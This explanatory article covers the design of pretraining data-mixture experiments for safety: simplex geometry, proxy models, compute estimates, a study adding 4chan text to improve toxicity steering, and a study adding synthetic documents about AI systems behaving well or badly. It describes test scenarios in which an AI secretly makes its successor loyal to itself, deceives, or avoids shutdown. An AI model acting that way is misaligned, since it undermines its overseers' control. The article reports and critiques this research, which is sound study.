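# Designing pretraining data mixture experiments to measure safety properties

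## What is a data mixture experiment?

In a data mixture experiment, researchers train several language models on different blends of text and compare them, keeping everything else, including the architecture and training settings, as constant as they can. If one model produces insults more often than another, or more often picks the harmful option in a test scenario, researchers first suspect the blend of text. Companies and research institutes run such experiments mostly to get more capable models for the same money. Fewer and newer experiments measure safety properties instead, such as how toxic a model's output is or how far a later intervention can reduce that toxicity.

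### How text becomes a model

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start at random values. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, software runs through a huge body of text. At every point, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the next token, which is already in the text.

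Researchers usually measure success by the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half contributes 0.69, one tenth contributes 2.30, and one contributes zero, so lower is better. Validation loss is the same average on text that the researchers kept out of training.

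Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant, typically by training it on example conversations and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. Many developers also add midtraining at the end of base-model training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a given text was in a model's training data, defines midtraining as further training on a smaller, higher-quality data mixture while the weight updates get smaller.

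*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, followed by 100 billion for midtraining and 50 to 100 billion of long documents, all before post-training.

Those 5.9 trillion tokens come from several sources, or kinds of text, each with its own share. Web pages make up 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%; the rest is mathematical web pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias. The Olmo developers chose these shares, which differ from the proportions in the cleaned text they had collected. Code was about 1.5% of that text, and they reached 6.9% by repeating it about three times over. They used a little more than half as many web tokens as they had.

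### Three sources and a triangle

Suppose a laboratory has three sources, web pages, code and forum posts, and will train each model on 10 billion tokens. Its usual mixture is 70% web, 20% code and 10% forum posts. It suspects that forum posts make models ruder, so it wants to double their share. The extra ten points have to come from somewhere, and there are several ways to find them:

| Mixture | Web | Code | Forum posts |
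|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Taken from web | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Taken from code | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Taken from both in proportion | 62.2% | 17.8% | 20% |

If the model trained on the second row is ruder than the one trained on the first, the cause could be more forum text or less web text, and comparing only those two runs can't distinguish between them. "The effect of forum posts" is therefore undefined until the researcher says what the forum posts replaced.

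Adding forum posts without removing anything does not avoid this. If the mixture keeps its 7 billion tokens of web text and 2 billion of code, forum posts reach 20% when they total 2.25 billion. The shares are then exactly those in the last row, but the run has grown to 11.25 billion tokens, so the models also differ in length of training.

All possible mixtures of three sources fit in a triangle. Each corner is a mixture with only one source, each edge contains the mixtures that leave one source out, and the centre is a third of each. The laboratory's usual mixture is mostly web data with a small share of forum posts, so it lies near the web corner and close to the edge with no forum posts. Raising the share of forum posts always lowers the share of at least one other source. With four sources the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and with more it becomes a shape with more than three dimensions.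 For any number of sources, the shape is called a simplex, and it contains every mixture whose shares are non-negative and sum to one.

Statisticians studied this geometry long before language models existed. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that it also arises in recipe problems, where the taste of a food depends on the proportions of its ingredients, and in problems such as splitting a fixed advertising budget across media. Statisticians call the function that gives the expected outcome at every point of the simplex the response surface. The term carries over to data mixtures, where each trained model is one measurement of the surface's height.

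### Train small, fit, choose

Most work on mixtures has a single goal, to find the point on the simplex that gives the lowest validation loss. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), gives this goal as a formula. Trying many mixtures at full size would cost far too much, so researchers use much smaller proxy models to stand in for the large model, called the target model.

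Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the procedure that has become common, and list six earlier methods that follow it:

1. Train many proxy models, each on a different mixture, and record how each one performs.
2. Fit a function that predicts performance from the shares.
3. Search that function for the mixture with the best predicted performance, and train the target model on it.

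The best-known example is *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of English text that includes web pages, patents, court opinions, e-mails and chat logs. They drew mixtures of these sources at random. A source's share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but sources with little text rarely got a large share. They trained 512 proxy models on these mixtures, each with nominally 1 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens. The outcome was validation loss on the Pile's general web pages.

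For the second step, Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of function. The first was linear, which multiplies each share by a coefficient and adds up the results. The second, LightGBM, adds up many small decision trees and can fit nonlinear relationships. Once fitted, such a function can evaluate a million candidate mixtures in less than ten seconds of processor time. They used the average of the 100 mixtures with the best predictions rather than the single best one.

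All of this rests on one assumption, that mixtures which do well in small models also do well in large ones. To test it, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, with mixtures that the fitted functions had never met, and compared the predicted order with the real one. Their yardstick was the rank correlation, which ignores the values and looks only at places in the order. With n mixtures, and d for the gap between a mixture's predicted and actual place, it is

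ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

when there are no ties. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If a function ranks four mixtures correctly except that it swaps the middle two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. The LightGBM predictions scored 0.97 on the 64 larger models, and the linear ones 0.88.

That is a strong result for ranking losses, but the practical gain is more modest. On a set of standard ability tests, a model trained on the RegMix mixture averaged 47.3 points, compared with 45.1 for a model trained on the Pile's original, hand-picked mixture. A model trained only on the Pile's general web pages averaged 46.8. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from guessing that more web text would help, though that guess would also have needed testing.

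Each run also has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the text. Two runs on the same mixture with different seeds give slightly different models. Liu and colleagues trained each of their 512 proxy models on a different mixture, which makes sense for a search because it covers the most mixtures for a given number of runs. But when two similar mixtures give different losses, one run of each isn't enough to show whether the difference came from the mixture or the seed.

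### Counting the computation

A rule of thumb makes the sizes of these runs comparable. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six arises because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model computes its prediction and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. The rule is now standard enough that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it to companies that must estimate their training computation. In one of the worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

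The rule gives 6 × 10¹⁵ operations for each RegMix proxy model and about 3 × 10¹⁸ for all 512. One of the 1-billion-parameter models takes 1.5 × 10²⁰, so all the proxies together use about 2% of the compute of a single larger run. However, Liu and colleagues' parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers and can have more parameters than the rest of a tiny model. Chen, Murray and colleagues checked the public RegMix code and found that the "1 million" models had closer to 15 million parameters. By that count, the proxies would use about 30% of the compute of the larger run. Anyone who copies the design should check which count a paper uses before budgeting compute from it.

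The other reference point is the ratio of tokens to parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) examines how to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text, and its result is usually summarized as about 20 tokens per parameter. One of its estimates pairs 1 billion parameters with 20 billion tokens, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Another gives 27 billion tokens for the same model size, so 20 is a rough guide, and it applies only to reaching the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation. Developers who expect many users train small models for far longer, because a small model costs less to run. Van Duijn and colleagues put Meta's Llama 3 8B at nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. In a mixture experiment, the ratio is mainly useful for checking whether a proxy model and the target model are at comparable points in training.

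### Mapping an effect is a different job from finding the best mixture

The evidence for the three-step workflow comes from loss and scores on ability tests. Whether it works equally well for toxicity or misaligned choices has to be tested separately, and much of the difficulty is that the goal changes.

In the earlier example of the laboratory with forum posts, toxicity might rise steadily with their share, stay flat up to 15% and then jump, or depend on forum posts only when the mixture contains little other conversational text. These three cases call for different policies on forum text, but a search for the least toxic mixture could lead to the same result in all of them, a mixture with no forum posts. A safety researcher wants to know the shape of the effect and how uncertain each part of it is, including for mixtures nobody would use to train a real product.

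High rank correlations are less reassuring when the goal is to estimate how much harm a given share of text does. A function can rank every mixture correctly and still be badly wrong about whether toxicity goes from 2% to 3% or from 2% to 30%. Liu and colleagues measured the error in predicted loss for new proxy models, but not for the larger models, because their loss sits at a different level. The missing measurement hardly matters for choosing a mixture, but it is the main thing needed to judge an estimate of harm.

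The choice of mixtures also depends on the experiment's goal. Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend centring the proxy runs on a mixture already believed to be good, if there is one. This suits a search but leaves few measurements in the rest of the simplex. Mao and Du instead choose mixtures that keep the fitted surface's average uncertainty low over the whole region, and they use the surface to identify which sources help or hinder each other. Their approach is much closer to what a safety experiment needs, though they too measured validation loss.

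Safety experiments also have to track several outcomes at once. The *Olmix* procedure averages 52 tasks into one number and minimises it. Toxicity and general ability are harder to average because a mixture can improve one and damage the other. There is no best mixture until someone decides how much ability to give up for a given drop in toxicity. It is more useful to fit a separate surface for each outcome and show where the outcomes conflict.

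Proxy workflows score base models, but most people only use models after post-training, which can reverse the ranking of the mixtures. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, at about 20,000 GPU-hours per run. Adding stories and articles about misbehaving AI systems, about 1% of the tokens, raised the rate at which the base model chose misaligned actions from 45% to 51%. After identical post-training, the model trained on this text chose them less often than the model trained without it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal with toxic text, where adding more made base models more toxic but steered models less toxic. In both cases, a surface fitted only to base models would have ranked the mixtures wrongly, so a safety experiment needs to apply the same post-training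 or steering to every mixture's model and measure it both before and after.

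## Does toxic training text make a model easier to steer?

Many developers filter insults, slurs and threats out of their training text because they expect this to make the model less toxic. Building on an earlier finding that toxicity filters have a drawback, Li and colleagues deliberately added toxic text in increasing amounts and tested how much of the resulting toxicity they could remove afterwards.

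### What toxicity filters cost

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of public text. The toxicity experiments used C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and the Perspective API, an automatic classifier that scores a text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). For each of five thresholds, they deleted every document that scored above it and trained a model on the rest.

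The strictest threshold, 0.3, deleted 39% of the text. Models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing toxicity. The strictest filter also lowered the average score on question-answering tests by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues noted that the smaller amount of text might explain that drop, but one of their runs suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. Deleting the least toxic 8% of C4 improved question answering by 1.7%, while deleting the most toxic 5% made it 0.7% worse. The model trained without the least toxic text was also the best at recognizing toxicity. However, the researchers did not repeat their runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

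They concluded that pretraining should prioritize recognizing toxicity, since developers have other ways to suppress toxic output later. They did not test whether those later methods work better on a model with more toxic text in its training data. Li and colleagues studied that question.

### How activation steering works

While a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Such a list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Activation steering makes use of this in three steps:

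1. Run the model on toxic and harmless texts and record the activations, usually at the last token.
2. Find the direction that separates the two groups, for instance by subtracting one group's average from the other's.
3. While the model writes, push its activations away from the toxic side.

If h is the list of activations, v the toxicity direction (with length one) and α the chosen strength, the third step replaces h with

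h′ = h − αv

The model's parameters don't change, so a developer can adjust α at any time. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li et al., 2025) lists five published methods of this kind. All five intervene on the activations and differ mainly in how they find the direction.

Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which acts on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Their model has 384 heads, 16 in each of 24 layers. For each head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that tries to tell toxic from harmless text using only that head's activations. They then steered only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes, with α set to 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong).

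Steering has side effects when directions overlap. Suppose the toxicity direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless concept. Moving the activations 10 units along the toxicity direction also moves them 8 units along the other, and the model gets worse at tasks unrelated to toxicity. If more toxic training text made the toxicity direction overlap less with others, the same reduction in toxicity would do less damage to the model's other abilities.

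### Twelve features in four dimensions

Li and colleagues first tested this idea in a toy model. They defined the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

All the directions have length one, so the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 for a feature at right angles to all others and 1 for a feature whose direction is the same as, or opposite to, another's. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere, since moving forward along one means moving backward along the other.

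The toy model was a transformer with four layers and only four dimensions for its activations. Its training text came from three random generators, each with its own four sequences, which makes 12 features. Twelve directions can't all be at right angles in four dimensions. With N features and M dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

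or more. The researchers made one generator rarer than the other two, varied how much text it supplied, and trained ten models with different seeds on each dataset. When the generator was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its text increased, their entanglement dropped to the average of the other features, about 0.8.

So a rare feature tends to share its direction with others, and more data containing that feature reduces the sharing. The toy result gives no reason to expect further gains once the feature is as common as the others, or to expect the harm that adding too much of this data caused in the larger models.

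### Adding 4chan text to clean text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They chose these sources because C4 is almost entirely clean and 4chan is almost entirely toxic, so the share of 4chan text could serve as the share of toxic text. They varied this share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They considered 25% far too high for a real product but included it to make sure that the best share lay inside the range. They trained two models on each of the six mixtures, using different seeds, and each run took up to 12 hours on 16 H100 graphics processors.

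Before any steering, the forum text had little effect on general ability. The average score on eight standard tests stayed between 0.51 and 0.52 at every share of forum text. The models got steadily better at recognizing toxic statements as that share grew, in line with what Longpre and colleagues had found.

Li and colleagues trained the probes on four fifths of 8,960 statements from Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless machine-written statements about demographic groups, and measured accuracy on the rest. Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25% forum text than in the one with none, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points for the difference. The average gain was only about one point, but the number of highly accurate heads also grew, which matters because steering uses only the best heads.

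The interval seems to treat the heads of two trained models as the sample. If so, it omits how much the result would change with other seeds. The comparison also covers only 0% and 25%, while the best results under steering came at 10%. The probes support the idea that toxic text gives toxicity a clearer direction, but they don't show why 10% would be better than 25%.

### Toxicity before and after steering

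To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts designed to draw out toxic endings. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. To see how much steering reduced the models' general ability, they measured the loss on ordinary web text.

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
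|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, toxicity rose with the share of forum text up to 20%. With steering, Toxigen scores fell as the share rose to 10%, then increased but stayed below the clean model's scores. This pattern held at all three steering strengths.

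Steered toxicity is the model's unsteered toxicity minus the amount steering removes. On Toxigen, 10% forum text raised the unsteered score by about 8 points, but medium steering removed 41 points instead of 13. As the share of forum text increases, steered toxicity would reach a low point and then rise if unsteered toxicity kept growing while the reduction from steering levelled off. The reduction might level off because the model already has a clear toxicity direction and more examples barely improve it. This is only one possible explanation. Li and colleagues note that too much toxic text may reduce steerability, but they do not identify the cause.

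The rows with equal steering strength are not a fair comparison, because the same α affects the two models differently. Strong steering raises the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the other model's by 0.61. A rise of 0.61 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to about 54% of its original value. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem.

 

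In that work, steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits the behaviour at increasing steering strengths. For the Toxigen column, this slope is a drop of 1.8 points per unit of α for the clean model and 3.7 for the model trained with forum text. By that measure the second model is about twice as steerable, but the slope doesn't measure the damage steering does to everything else.

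Comparing settings with a similar loss is fairer. The clean model with strong steering has a loss of 2.88, and the 10% model with medium steering has a loss of 2.85. On Toxigen, the 10% model scores 8.19 and the clean model 19.82, a large advantage for the toxic mixture. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 10% model has no advantage, scoring 14.28 to the clean model's 13.33. At lower loss, the 10% model has an advantage on both sets. With weak steering, it scores 20.09 on Real Toxicity Prompts at a loss of 2.65, while linear interpolation between the clean model's weak and medium settings gives about 23.9 at that loss.

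Prompting, a simpler intervention, gave a similar result. When Li and colleagues put an instruction to be respectful and unbiased in front of each prompt, the 10% model scored lower than the clean model on both Toxigen (29.07 compared with 32.12) and Real Toxicity Prompts (24.84 compared with 31.00). Both models had a loss of 2.62.

### Finetuning instead of steering

Most developers rely on further training rather than steering, so Li and colleagues also tried supervised finetuning on example answers and direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, two standard post-training methods.

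| 4chan share | Finetuning: Toxigen | Finetuning: Real Toxicity Prompts | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

After supervised finetuning, the differences are about two points at most, too small to mean much with two seeds per mixture. The DPO results are much stronger. At 10% forum text, toxicity is 11 points lower on Toxigen and less than half as high on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the loss is almost the same (2.73 vs. 2.71). This may be the experiment's best evidence, because it holds on both sets of prompts and doesn't depend on choosing a steering strength.

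The location of the low point is less certain than the dip itself. It falls at 15% on Toxigen and 10% on Real Toxicity Prompts, and the scores at those two shares never differ by more than 0.6. These results support only a rough range of 10 to 15%, and only for this model size, amount of text and forum.

### Weak points in the design

Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant so that a lack of clean text could not explain a bad result. As a result, models with more forum text also trained for longer, on totals ranging from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. A model with 10% forum text should have trained on about 22.3 billion tokens, 11% more than the model trained only on C4.

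She et al. give some reason to think that longer training could explain the better steering. They steered saved versions of one model from different points in its pretraining. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through, when the effect rose sharply, even though the model could already express anger when prompted. Still, 11% more text seems unlikely to turn a drop of 13 points into one of 41. Li et al. did not repeat the steering tests on models trained on equal numbers of tokens. They compared such models only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy went from 31.2% with no forum text to 32.8% with 20% forum text.

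A control run would settle this. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026)

 contains an example for a related question. In that experiment, deleting all toxic sentences from a small training collection reduced the model's social bias, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not. The equivalent here would be a model trained on C4 plus 2.2 billion extra tokens of harmless text, ideally from another forum.

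The reported totals also don't match the percentage labels. If 20.1 billion tokens of C4 make up 75% of the mixture, the total should be 26.8 billion. If "25%" means a quarter of the amount of C4, the total should be 25.1 billion. The reported maximum is 25.7 billion, which implies 5.6 billion tokens of forum text, or 21.8% of the mixture, if the amount of C4 was constant. Either the top share is closer to 22% than 25%, or the amount of C4 was not quite constant. This hardly affects the comparison between 0% and 10%, but it matters for fitting a curve through all six shares.

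Another problem is that Li and colleagues chose 10% because steered toxicity was lowest there, then used the same scores to show that it beat other methods. Picking the lowest of several noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. *LocUS* (2026), a study of steering methods, avoids this by choosing steering strength on 637 validation prompts and reporting results on 1,273 others. A mixture experiment would need both new prompts and new training runs at the chosen share, with new seeds, because part of the noise comes from the training run. The selection probably exaggerates the size of the advantage, but it can't have created the advantage, since steered toxicity was also below the clean model's at the higher shares.

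Finally, the experiments use a single forum, 4chan, to represent all toxic text. The posts come from its "politically incorrect" board and are more informal and conversational than C4, as well as more offensive. A model trained on them therefore gets more practice with slang and argument as well as abuse. Toxigen's toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities, which are also frequent targets on such a board. This overlap might explain why the advantage at similar loss is so much larger on Toxigen than on Real Toxicity Prompts, but testing that would require a second source of toxic text.

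### Do common concepts get clearer directions?

The proposed mechanism is that more examples of a concept give it a clearer direction, and that a clearer direction makes steering work better. Other researchers have tested these two claims separately.

The best evidence for the first comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 24 kinds of factual relation, such as a country and its largest city. For each relation, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's activations for the answer from its activations for the subject. They then used the formula to edit the subject's activations and counted how often the model switched to the intended answer. This success rate rose with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. It was consistently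 above 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter one.

A model can also recall a fact without representing it in this simple way. One of the models correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average.

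All this fits the idea that rare concepts are harder to steer. But Merullo and colleagues counted relations in existing training text without changing how often they appeared, so common relations may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Their thresholds also don't carry over to toxicity. An insult has no fixed subject and answer to count, and 20 billion tokens of web text probably contain far more than 4,000 insults even after cleaning.

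Several studies support the second link. She and colleagues found that steering began to work as the activations for a concept became easier to separate with a straight boundary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 36 datasets of model behaviours, steering had a larger effect and pushed fewer examples the wrong way when the two groups of activations were further apart along the steering direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) covers 24 families of concepts and finds that steering works best for those that a linear readout of the activations can already detect. These studies compare concepts or stages of training, but none of them changes a source's share of the training data and then steers the resulting models. Of the studies discussed here, only the experiment with 4chan text tests both links together.

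### Later experiments with filtered text

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that removing all harmful text can backfire, but they tested different things. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training and further training on harmless mathematics problems. A model trained on unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time, and one trained only on the safest text complied 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of the harmful text, with explanations of why it was harmful, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding refusals and moral lessons as well lowered it to 20.0%.

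Maini and colleagues suggest that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to learn how to respond to it. If so, their results also suggest that the material need not be raw abuse, since the rewritten text did better than the original. Rewriting is a serious alternative to adding 4chan posts, but Li and colleagues did not test it. They did try labelling the training text by toxicity and then prompting for the non-toxic label. The better of two such methods scored 18.99 on Toxigen with a loss of 2.73, but hardly changed the score on Real Toxicity Prompts.

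In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the rewritten text, refusals and warning tags entered a training run of 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This is the opposite of the 4chan result, where the clean base model was less toxic and became the more toxic one only after an intervention, though Sam and colleagues present the two results as agreeing. Their own form of steering is a better comparison. It discards possible continuations when the model predicts that a warning tag is likely to come next. This worked best in models that had trained with tagged harmful text from the start, and those models also separated safe from harmful text most clearly. However, they had also seen more refusals and rewritten text, so timing and quantity changed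 together. Sam and colleagues respond that more of this text did not consistently make models safer. Five of their team also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, so the two papers' results are not independent.

Image generators offer a partial counterexample. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data made the generators safer without a consistent loss of quality. But later finetuning on safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition.

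O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the clearest limit on the claim in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The resulting models lacked knowledge of the subject and resisted attempts to restore it with up to 300 million tokens of further training. To reconcile this with the results on toxicity, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish propensities from knowledge. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise information, so a model may pick up these tendencies even from filtered text, and a clear internal representation of them may help developers control them. Technical facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents from the training data leaves little to suppress. The distinction is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results it explains,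 and they call it speculative.

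## Does text about AI systems change how a model behaves?

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, from news reports to film plots in which a machine deceives its makers. If most of it describes AI systems that scheme, a model may treat scheming as normal behaviour for the AI assistant it becomes in post-training. Tice and colleagues call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. They mostly added documents that other language models had written for the experiment, whereas the 4chan experiment changed the share of an existing source.

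### Four models and two sets of questions

Each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four main versions differ in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text, including whatever it happens to contain about AI.
- The filtered model trained on the same text after a keyword filter had removed most documents about AI.
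- The misaligned-text model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system takes a harmful action.
- The aligned-text model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system faces the same kind of situation and acts well.

The outcome measure is a set of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI system's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions, basing them on texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other models wrote about 2,800 documents showing the good choice and about as many showing the bad one, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The remaining 1,503 questions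 were based on a textbook and had no matching documents.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained models received no system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Model | Base, matching questions | Base, held-out questions | Post-trained, matching | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
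| Misaligned text | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned text | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The drop from 40% to 6% on held-out questions rules out the simplest explanation, that the aligned-text model had memorized answers to particular questions. It's weaker evidence that the model's behaviour changed generally, because both sets of questions share an author, a format and many themes, such as deception and avoiding shutdown.

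### What each comparison isolates

Comparing the aligned-text model with the misaligned-text model gives the cleanest result. Both were trained on the same amount of extra text about the same situations, so their training data differs mainly in what the AI system in the documents does and why. The two base models differ by 42 points on matching questions and 34 points on held-out ones.

The aligned-text model differs from the unfiltered one in several ways. Tice and colleagues added the aligned documents on top of the existing text, which made the run about 1% longer, and the added text is synthetic and resembles the test. A neutral control would add as many synthetic documents about something else, or about AI systems doing routine work. Their results include 11 base models but no such control. The misaligned-text model was trained on just as much text about the test's situations and still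 scored 51%, so familiarity with those situations could explain at most part of the drop to 9%.

The filtered model is harder to interpret. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, because the researchers preferred removing harmless documents to missing relevant ones. It flagged any document containing certain terms, such as "OpenAI" or "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". One removed document was a report on a university discussion of AI ethics. To keep the run at 500 billion tokens, the researchers filled the gap with random repeats of the remaining documents. The filtered data therefore lacked nearly all text about AI, good or bad, as well as some unrelated text, and repeated about a tenth of the rest. With all these differences, comparing the two models can't show that negative portrayals raised the unfiltered model's score.

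This set of four gives only weak evidence that misaligned text made the base model worse. The rate rose by six points on matching questions and did not rise on held-out ones. Each mixture had only one training run, and the error bars cover only different wordings of the prompt. Each question also appeared with its two options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position of all the models the team trained. Its 45% and the misaligned-text model's 51% could both come from models with no clear preference for either answer.

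### The same documents, earlier or later

Further runs give much stronger evidence that misaligned text can do harm. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. These late versions used 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion when the documents were included throughout training. All rates below are for matching questions, and the post-trained models again had no system prompt.

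| When the documents entered | Aligned text, base | Aligned text, post-trained | Misaligned text, base | Misaligned text, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| After midtraining | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

Rates of 67% and 74% are well above guessing, and the rates on held-out questions were similar (60% and 68%). Documents added late in training shifted the base models most in both directions, with less than a tenth of the text.

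In the table, the reversal after post-training, where the model with misaligned text ended up better than the unfiltered one, also appears only when the misaligned text ran throughout training. With late insertion, the post-trained models stayed about ten points worse than the unfiltered model's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as in the 4chan experiment. That may be right, but the misalignment rate in the run with misaligned text throughout had already fallen sharply in the first 8 billion or so tokens of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents had not changed. The researchers found no obvious error in the setup. Since the reversal depends on this single run, it would be the first one to repeat with a new seed.

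Adding aligned text throughout training gave the best result after post-training, but adding it in a short stage at the end was only two points behind. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the first approach used eleven times as much synthetic text.

The advantage persisted through another 730 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. It did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. All four main models became broadly misaligned after finetuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The documents also lowered the average score on seven ability tests, from 49% for the post-trained unfiltered model to 45% for the one with aligned text throughout, again based on single runs.

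Ordinary training can evidently reach scores similar to the 13% on this test. Two finished models from outside the study were tested under the same conditions. Olmo 3 7B, which never trained on these documents, made the misaligned choice 15% of the time, and Olmo 2 7B did so 17% of the time. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, Olmo 2 7B scored 8% and the aligned-text model scored 9%. The Olmo models differ from Tice and colleagues' models in many ways.

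### Why the stories failed

Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction during midtraining. One was about 880 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The other was 350 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character identified by a special token. Both did much worse than the documents based on the test questions, even though the first collection contained more text.

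The researchers offer two explanations. Many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery, and the stories rarely involve the high-stakes decisions that appear in the test. The first is a reason to write denser text, and the second to write text closer to the behaviour of interest. Telling them apart would require training on stories about the test's situations, or on dense articles about everyday ones. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses a related design that varies the form but keeps the content similar, comparing synthetic documents with question-and-answer pairs.

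### A stronger model with reasoning training

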